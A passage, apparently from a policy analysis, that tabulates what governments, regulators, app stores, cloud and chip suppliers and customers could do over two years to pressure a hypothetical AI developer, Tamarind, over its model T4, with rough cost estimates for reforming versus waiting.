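| Gatekeeper | First month | Sixth month | Twenty-fourth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Order T4 withdrawn, on doubtful legal grounds | Stop buying from Tamarind | Require a licence, if Congress has passed a law |
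| California | Open an investigation | Sue for up to $1 million per violation | Sue again over new violations |
| European Commission | Demand documents | Ask Tamarind to restrict T4 | Fine it up to 3 percent of revenue ($60 million) |
| App stores | Stop new downloads | Readmit the app or keep it out | The same |
| Cloud companies | Ask questions while contracts run | Refuse extra capacity | Decline to renew |
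| Chip makers | Very little, as installed chips keep working | Delay new orders | Withhold chips for the next big training run |
| Business customers | Leave, if among the first twelfth to renew | Leave, if among the first half | Leave at a second renewal |

California can act because its law requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, but the penalty is trivial for Tamarind. The cloud companies must each decide on their own, or they risk an antitrust suit.

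In the first month, customers affect Tamarind's decision mainly through how many it expects to leave. Suppose a quarter of businesses leave when their contracts come up for renewal. Tamarind then loses customers worth $25 million a year by the end of the first month, $150 million by the sixth and $300 million by the twelfth. Suppose also that the reforms would delay its next model by two months and cost $100 million in sales. The customers lost by the end of the fourth month would have paid that much in a year, so a chief executive who sees this coming starts to reform at once. If only one business in fifty leaves, the loss reaches just $24 million a year by the twelfth month, and waiting is cheaper.

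If Tamarind reforms, it can finish the test and appoint the officer within weeks. The third item must wait for the next model. If that model is ready in the seventh month and passes the outside check, Tamarind could be off the list by the eighth, 20 months sooner than the typical country.

Tamarind could instead publish T4's weights in the second month. The Commission and the app stores could then do little about T4, because anyone could copy it and remove its safeguards. Even if Tamarind kept the weights secret, other companies' open models would probably match a frontier model like T4 within the year, if the Singapore estimate holds. A gatekeeper that waits until the sixth month would therefore have at most about half a year in which restricting T4 keeps its abilities out of reach.

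By the twenty-fourth month, T4 is obsolete, and the gatekeepers have power only over whatever Tamarind wants to train next. Tamarind would still need American chips, since Washington is unlikely to let an American company switch to Huawei's. If Tamarind were based in Shenzhen instead, it might never have depended on American cloud companies and might already run T4 on Huawei chips. Foreign customers, regulators and app stores could still shut it out of their own markets, but only the Chinese government could stop its next training run.
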